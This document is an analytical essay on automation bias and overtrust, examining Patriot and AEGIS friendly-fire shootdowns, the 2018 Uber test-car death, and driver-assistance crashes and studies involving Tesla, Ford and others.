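McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), argues that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF had often performed poorly in exercises too, and was puzzled that no one had found the will to fix it.

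Because of these failures, the computer's classification deserved less trust. The crew's trust might have been reasonable with reliable IFF and a full picture of the airspace. But the crew had neither, so a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an object was hostile, since a friendly aircraft could also appear not to answer. Training could have taught crews to take this into account, but repairing the equipment would have helped even crews who trusted the computer completely.

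### The Navy's approach

The Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job on ships and can also fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown's CSET, compares how the two services use their systems and describes the Army as biased toward the machine and the Navy as biased toward people. On AEGIS ships, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending aircraft to check.

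Keeping a person in charge isn't enough to produce this kind of skepticism. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a human confirmed the mistaken engagement. If a crew approves whatever the computer recommends, semi-automatic mode works much like automatic mode.

Skepticism of automation can also lead to failures. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more.

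The comparison has limits. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. It also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct IFF response. An AEGIS crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado too. A few shootdowns can't establish which service's approach is safer overall, but they do suggest that replacing "trust the system" with "distrust the system" would be a poor remedy.

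### Training after the shootdowns

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added incidents like the two shootdowns to training and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. It also installed a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe replaced putting launchers on standby. But the Army didn't substantially lengthen training, and it kept moving people to new jobs before they became expert.

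In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems from the war. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Testers changed the scripts of some test events to work around the crews' lack of preparation. His team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, with a promise to fix the problems later.

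This account matches the worry about deadlines more closely than anything in the record of the shootdowns, because it describes people making a test easier and then urging evaluators to accept a system whose known problems had not been fixed. But it comes from one participant, and the pressure was to release software rather than to raise trust.

Later testing found many of the same weaknesses. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in its fiscal year 2013 report that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as in the two previous user tests. The Army had also moved many experienced operators out of the unit before the test. DOT&E repeated its advice to launch some test targets unannounced. Crews who know a target is coming have little reason to doubt the computer when it reports one. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests,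 especially when events departed from the script.

### Friendly fire since 2024

The Navy later had a shootdown that also involved misplaced trust in equipment. In December 2024, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The destroyed jet's two crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of integrated training, too little "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

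The details in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) resemble the Tornado case. The ship's sailors had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, although both had been failing for weeks. They probably read too much into the jets not being identified as friendly. An official in the strike group complained that joint training had meant finishing one item and moving "down the list," with no chance to try again when something didn't work. The published findings don't trace the sailors' overtrust in their identification equipment to any effort to raise trust.

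Two shootdowns in 2026 look less relevant to ground-based air defense. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the loss of three jets in March to Kuwaiti air defenses. But preliminary accounts in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. Phillips's *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026) reports that another US aircraft shot down an F-16 in December through what the military called "incorrect targeting."

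## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Uber's self-driving car unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had deadlines and a measure of how comfortable its rides felt, whereas the US Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system without any known deadline. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Reporters later linked her death to Uber's plans to give its new chief executive a smooth ride. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about the crash.

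### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs it from the car's data. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise, when it approached Herzberg in the dark at about 45 mph.

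| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
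| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was crossing the road steadily.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber's rules for emergencies then applied, which covered any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. Under these rules, the software held off braking for one second to check that the danger was real and to give the operator time to take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after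 that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car might have hit her even if its braking had not been suppressed. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it was about 22 meters away when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once, as abruptly as Uber's limits allowed, it would probably still have hit her at about 30 mph or more. Under the looser limit on abruptness that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, and she would have been much more likely to survive. The bigger failure was that the software had tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would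 cross.

### One person to catch every failure

Volvo sells this model with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber turned both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved these problems. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

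Volvo's system was off and Uber's own braking was restricted, so avoiding a collision depended on the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before impact.

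The operator's job was to watch the road and the software, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to record unusual events on a tablet. She had to notice emergencies unaided, because the software gave no signal when it began to hold back the brakes. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was about to hand back control, and she took the controls three seconds later. With the same response time, even a warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late.

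The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that she had already made the same trip successfully 73 times. But in March 2018 Uber was struggling to meet its Arizona target of 13 miles between human interventions, according to a New York Times article reposted on Dailymotion as *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. If her car did no better than that target on the 11.2-mile Tempe loop, she would have had to intervene more than 60 times in those 73 trips.

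She had therefore probably seen plenty of failures, though perhaps few dangerous ones. In the life-support experiments, experiencing a failure protected people mainly against failures of the same kind. Dozens of clumsy turns may have taught her little about how the car would respond to someone crossing in the dark. Alternatively, she may have known well that the car was unreliable and just been bored. The NTSB had good evidence of what she did but no measure of how much she trusted the car.

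### Uber's oversight of its operators

Until the fall of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one ready to take over the driving and the other logging events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator. It told investigators that the new tablet had made logging easier and that the change let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet was simpler, but pointed out that one person now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The second person could also watch the road, and their presence reminded the operator to pay attention. They would presumably have noticed if the operator had a television show playing.

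Uber could have noticed too, because each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even these checks caught 18 operators breaking the cell phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but it fired nine and retrained the other nine. So Uber knew operators were using their phones and could have guessed it was catching only some of them. The operator in the crash had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched video of her at work.

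The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager for its road testing. Its head of operations also had that duty but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

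Managers had heard some of these concerns before the crash. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that had warned top management about frequent accidents. A few days before Herzberg's death, a lead operator emailed the head of the unit a long list of complaints about how Uber ran the operator program. Operators' biggest complaint was the move to one person per car. The problem in this case was more that nobody acted on the warnings in time than that people failed to report them.

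### A smooth ride for the chief executive

The email about the operator program comes from a November 2018 investigation by the news site Business Insider, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees of the unit. The employees said managers feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become chief executive in 2017, would shut the unit down. The managers planned a demonstration ride for him around April 2018, which employees called "Dara's ride," and a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

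In November 2017 the product team sent engineers a requirements document for the year-end demonstration. The team asked them to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed at most one "bad experience" per ride. These requirements were close to a trust target because they set a measure and a date for winning over passengers, though the measure was comfort rather than trust.

Uber already used the term "bad experience" for an incident in which the car braked too hard, jerked or did something else that might startle a passenger, according to Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, a BuzzFeed News story about a leaked company report. In one week of March 2017, the cars averaged two miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and seven on another. If these incidents happen at random, a car that averages seven miles between them would meet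 the limit on only about half of its 11-mile rides, and a car that averages two miles would meet it on about one ride in 40. The cars had presumably improved by November, but a software developer still told Business Insider that the requirement was "an awfully high bar."

A comfort score is a poor guide to safety because an emergency stop lowers it whether or not the danger was real. The score also doesn't reflect hazards that the software ignores, since a passenger feels nothing unusual unless the car hits something. An engineer could therefore improve the score by making the software better at recognizing hazards, or more quickly by making it respond to fewer of them.

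Khosrowshahi couldn't have learned much about safety from a good ride either. In 2016, Uber's truck division, Otto, staged a successful demonstration by delivering beer along 120 miles of Colorado highway with the driver in the back, after practicing on that route for a month. Steven Shladover, a transportation researcher, told Anand that such a show was "nice for marketing purposes" but proved nothing about whether the technology was ready. By 2025 Khosrowshahi was saying that people will trust autonomous cars only if they are around ten times safer than human drivers, according to Jones (2025), in *Uber CEO*. No one can judge that from a single trip, because even human drivers complete nearly all their trips without a crash.

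### Miles per intervention

Uber also tracked how far its cars went before a human had to take over. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reported an average of 0.8 miles in March 2017, so a target of 13 miles a year later was ambitious. That target was still far below the 5,595 miles that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, averaged between "disengagements" in California in 2017 (Waymo, 2019). The gap is partly due to different counting methods, because Waymo left out routine handovers while Uber's figure could include a car returning control near the end of a trip.

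Worse, operators can improve the measure by intervening less. Suppose a fleet drives 1,200 miles with 100 interventions, an average of 12 miles per intervention. If operators let eight doubtful situations play out instead of taking over, the average rises to just over 13 miles and the fleet meets its target with the same software. In a safety report after the crash, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives," as Business Insider noted. Waymo also argued for looking at more than disengagements.

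This is a clear case of a company admitting that a progress target could discourage people from checking a machine. But the target probably doesn't explain what the operator did in Tempe, because she wasn't looking at the road and so wasn't deciding whether to intervene. Her own bonus depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

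Other employees had stronger reasons to hurry. Several people at the company told Business Insider that some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for all the unit's bad behavior. Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had recently ended the practice.

### Did the planned ride contribute to the crash?

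The best evidence that it did is the timing. Two days after the product team set the limit on bad experiences, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. A few weeks later the engineers restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

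The engineers gave safety as their reason, writing in their email that emergency maneuvers carried "real-world risk" if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. Uber gave investigators similar reasons. In 2018 it said it wanted to reduce the potential for erratic behavior, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, records a concern about false alarms.

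That concern was reasonable. Employees said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, though Uber denied that its cars stopped for them. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

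But the engineers' reasoning had a gap, because an operator who might be too slow to cancel an unnecessary stop might also be too slow to make a necessary one. The engineers were relying more heavily on the operator within weeks of Uber's decision to remove the second operator. This looks like a serious mistake whatever the motive, and people sincerely worried about false alarms can make it without trying to please their boss.

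Two days is also a short time to conceive and agree on such a change, so the engineers may have been planning it already. Employees disagreed about motives too. Some thought managers wanted a smooth ride to make Khosrowshahi believe the car was further along than it was. Others blamed poor communication, saying that teams did not know another team had disabled a feature.

Neither the NTSB's final report nor its docket reports on operations and on automation mention the planned ride, the limit on bad experiences or the milestone bonuses. The final report came out a year after Business Insider's story, so investigators had ample time to learn of the claim. They may have been unable to confirm it, or may have thought that the engineers' motives didn't matter to the cause of the crash. The docket also contains Uber's safety report and an outside review of its safety culture, so investigators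 may have known about the pressure even though the main reports don't mention it.

Business Insider and The New York Times both reported the plan for the ride. According to Autofile, a trade publication, the Times wrote soon after the crash that managers in Arizona wanted to give Khosrowshahi a "glitch-free ride" in April and were under mounting pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. The ride never took place on public roads, because Uber stopped testing after the crash.

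The ride may have made it easier to approve a change that engineers already wanted for other reasons. There is a stronger case that pressure to make progress contributed to the crash by leading Uber to remove the second operator. Uber said that using one operator per car let it run more cars, which meant more test miles. But a company can want more test miles without wanting anyone to trust its cars, so this is better evidence that schedule pressure is harmful than that trust targets are.

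### Whose trust Uber wanted

Uber wanted to win the trust of its chief executive and of future passengers. The crash suggests that a company can make a machine more pleasant for the people it wants to impress by leaving more of the hard work to the person supervising it. Restricting the car's braking would have made the ride smoother for a passenger, but it also meant that the car might do almost nothing in the emergencies where the operator most needed help. Nobody has reported a goal of raising the operators' trust, so the crash doesn't show that a trust target makes operators trust a machine too much.

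Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, the same month as the comfort requirement. For the next four months, the only person in the cars who might have needed a smooth ride was the employee supervising them. Uber could have accepted some uncomfortable stops during testing, as long as they didn't cause rear-end crashes, and worked on comfort later.

The operators also helped win other people's trust. According to the NTSB, their duties included driving the cars to "demonstrate the safety and reliability" of the technology and acting as an "ambassador" for it to the public. That is an awkward role for someone whose main job is to expect the car to fail. There's no sign that it affected the operator on the night of the crash, but a company that wants its operators to stay wary would do better to give the publicity work to someone else.

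After the crash, Uber took some of the burden off its operators. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking, and reported no increase in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. That suggests the trade-off between emergency braking and false alarms wasn't permanent, though it doesn't show that the November 2017 software could have braked safely at 45 mph.

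The pressure to impress people continued after the crash. In September 2018, with the cars still off public roads, the unit's senior managers heard at a meeting that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019," according to documents seen by Business Insider. Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

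## Driver assistance on public roads

Uber paid an employee to supervise its test car, but companies that sell driver assistance leave that job to their customers, who get little training and may do it every day for years. Crash investigations and month-long studies of ordinary drivers leave little doubt that many people come to rely on these systems too much. The reasons are harder to establish. People may get used to a system that usually works, its design may let them stop watching the road, or the company may encourage them to rely on it in order to sell cars.

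### Williston and Mountain View

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering and holding the car at 74 mph. Tesla hadn't designed it to detect crossing traffic, so it didn't slow down or sound a warning. The driver didn't react either, and he died. In its 2017 report, the NTSB found that he'd had enough time to avoid the truck.

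Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. It detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes of use on that trip. At highway speeds, the first warning came only after one to five minutes, and the driver could restart the sequence by touching the wheel. He once went almost six minutes, or about seven miles, without a detected touch.

The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road at Williston had ordinary intersections, but the car's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph. A driver who judged the system's limits by what the car permitted would have got them wrong. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to his overreliance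 by letting him disengage for so long and by working on roads the manual ruled out.

The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions and to find a better way to sense drivers' attention. Tesla had not replied two years later, according to Fortune (2019). By then another driver had died, in March 2018 in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a barrier at 71 mph. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, which again cites overreliance and ineffective monitoring.

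In both cases, investigators inferred overreliance from what the driver did. They couldn't know whether the driver believed the car would handle everything or knew the risk and took it anyway. The difference matters because better information would help only the first kind of driver.

### Ford's camera

Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, addressed both of the NTSB's main complaints about Autopilot. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode works only on mapped highways with ramps. Even so, in early 2024 two drivers using it hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's final report on both crashes, includes data from the cameras.

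In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked three times at the car's central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. BlueCruise gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each of his glances at the road restarted the clock. In principle, a driver could look at the screen for 4.8 of every five seconds and never get a warning.

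He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after a longer look away, but five seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, has stricter rules for its top ratings. It expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, and another kind of warning when short glances away total ten seconds within half a minute. Under the first rule, the car would have warned him sooner, but the second might not have helped, because a two-second look at the road resets the count and he may have taken one between the warnings. A woman driving ahead of him without cruise control had just changed lanes to avoid the same car.

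In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the system consistently classified him as watching the road.

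Monitoring mattered because the car was unlikely to stop by itself. To prevent false alarms from signs and overpasses, Ford designed its cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Uber faced much the same trade-off. Separate automatic emergency braking remains available at those speeds, but Ford wouldn't expect it to recognize a stopped car on a highway at night. The manual doesn't mention the 65 mph cutoff, and drivers see the car slow for moving traffic on almost every trip, so they learn to rely on it in traffic without learning about the exception. They may well trust the system the right amount on average but far too much when a stopped car is ahead at highway speed, where a crash can be fatal.

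The road restriction was also less protective than it sounds. The Philadelphia car was traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving there, and Ford didn't require drivers to switch on the feature that ties cruising speed to the speed limit. Drivers who did switch it on could still set it to 20 mph over the limit.

The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance. That seems sound for San Antonio, but the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without any automation. Ford pointed to her impairment in its reply and told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures." This is true, but a system can work as designed and still let people stop watching the road. Federal regulators had three investigations of BlueCruise pending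 when the report came out, Shepardson reported for Reuters. However, crash investigations can't show how many crashes Ford's camera has prevented.

### A month with the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has looked at what happens on ordinary trips. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it lent volunteers cars and recorded how they drove for about a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and controls speed. At first they were about as attentive with it as without it. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures. IIHS had originally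 published smaller increases, then found errors in how it had coded the video.)

Ten people is a small sample, and a larger study had more mixed results. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) covers 29 people who drove the same model of car, in three groups with different software versions. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month, but it stayed about the same in the third, whose cars had updated attention reminders. The researchers couldn't attribute this to the update, because they had also started to recruit people who drove more on highways. Even the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system.

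This is good evidence of ordinary habituation, since nobody was trying to sell the volunteers a car. They also presumably knew that the researchers were recording them, which should have made them more careful. But some were distracted from the start, so habituation can't be the whole explanation.

The same publication reports on 14 people who had never used driver assistance and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded by nudging the wheel. When they were too slow, the warnings escalated, and in the worst cases Autopilot stopped the car and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. That happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver.

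| | Change from first week to fourth |
|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | Up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated | Down 64% |
| Looking away, hands off or doing something else around the time of a reminder | Up |

These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, so a company that judged safety by the number of escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that they were improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because force on the wheel is a fair sign of attention only until drivers learn that the car measures it. Drivers also had some reason to treat the reminders as a nuisance, since so many went to people who were already holding the wheel.

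None of these studies measured crashes. IIHS points out that it's hard to compare the safety effects of many short lapses with those of fewer long ones.

### How design affects attention

The drivers in these studies got used to a particular car, and its design seems to affect how far their attention drifts. The NTSB cites a 2025 study in which drivers multitasked considerably more with newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, than with the same maker's older ones. It also cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver, which found that drivers notice the less precise lane-keeping and stay more engaged. A smoother system may therefore leave the driver less ready when it fails, even if it fails less often. Uber's limit on "bad experiences" would also have pushed its engineers toward smoothness.

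IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require constant supervision, so the question measures overtrust about as directly as a survey can. The underlying study, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli's *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 users of each system, so chance can't explain the gap between Nissan and the other two.

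The systems' design may explain this. Nissan's system required hands on the wheel and kept working when the driver steered a little, whereas the GM and Tesla systems stopped centering the car in its lane, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. GM's Super Cruise, which had the most overconfident users, also allowed hands-free driving. Perhaps drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel infer that the car doesn't need them.

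But the three makers also differ in price, advertising and customers, and Mueller and colleagues caution that the results may not generalize from one group of owners to another. The product names may also matter, since Nissan's includes the word "Assist". A stronger test would be to lend similar people the same car with different steering settings, and then vary the product name in the same way.

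### Names and a staged video

Tesla's public messages about Autopilot have long conflicted. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that after the Williston crash, Tesla described Autopilot as an "assist feature" that required hands on the wheel at all times. Yet in 2016 it had released a video of a car that appears to drive itself, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons." Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the footage later turned out to be staged. The video resembles the selective demonstrations that a trust target might encourage, except that it showed something the car couldn't reliably do.

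California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and over advertising that began in 2021. The judge wrote that Tesla was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). In December 2025 the DMV agreed that Tesla had broken state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV first gave the company 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla dropped the word from its marketing in the state and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already renamed Full Self-Driving to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)."

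The decision establishes that the names were legally misleading, but it doesn't show how many drivers they misled. In the survey, users of Super Cruise were more overconfident than users of Autopilot, which suggests the name may not be the main problem.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, 2026) and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

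The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Tesla's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had made up a story that blamed the car, even though the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it.

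Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports the appeal, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to making companies liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. That objection is somewhat persuasive for a car built in 2019, when the United States had no standard for monitoring drivers, as was still the case in 2026.

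The verdict is weak evidence about what causes overtrust. Jurors could have blamed Tesla for the name "Autopilot", for the monitoring, or for letting the system run on that road. Drivers also reached for dropped phones long before driver assistance existed. McGee's case would support the argument about marketing only if Tesla's statements led him to take his eyes off the road.

### The Autopilot recall

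Federal regulators took years to decide that overreliance could be a defect. After the Williston crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested Autopilot's collision avoidance and closed its investigation without finding a defect, though it said this did not rule one out. It opened another investigation in 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. NHTSA was concerned that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers' attention.

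In April 2024 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had since crashed. It noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could reverse it. The concern was sensible, because volunteers in the IIHS study had quickly learned to manage the warnings, and more frequent reminders may just teach people to nudge the wheel more often.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that by July 2026 the agency had stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in fog and other poor visibility, in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control. Another investigation covers 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws. The failure to alert drivers in fog matters most for calibration,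 because a driver who has used the system for months in clear weather has not seen how it behaves in fog and relies on an alert to know when it can't see.

### What Tesla's safety figures show

Tesla's main answer to its critics is that Autopilot makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas not using it. If the two figures described similar driving, the benefit would be large enough to outweigh a few cases of overreliance.

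The figures compare different kinds of driving. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose a car crashes once per seven million highway miles and once per million miles elsewhere, and Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If owners always used it on highways and never elsewhere, it would appear to make driving seven times safer. A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather, the cars and the drivers. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require standard reports of crashes and of miles driven with these systems. NHTSA now requires reports of some crashes, but the NTSB considers NHTSA's response unacceptable.

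In 2020, IIHS wrote that automatic control of speed and following distance might have safety benefits, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding automatic steering. The systems have improved since then.

Even a fair comparison would measure how safe the car and driver are together. It wouldn't show whether the driver trusts the car the right amount, because a good safety record might come from a car that seldom fails or from a driver who catches its failures. If the driver is catching many failures, using that record to persuade her to relax could make the two less safe.

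Critics can misread crashes too. In June 2026 a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left the road and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving. Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Commercial pressure

Carmakers have a financial motive to encourage reliance on driver assistance. Malay Mail (2024) noted that they are racing to sell these features because the technology makes driving easier and brings in revenue. Ford charges a subscription for hands-free driving, and Musk's pay award depends partly on subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. Frequent alerts from a driver-monitoring camera make the product less pleasant to use, so a company that wants people to keep paying has a reason to let drivers look away for longer.

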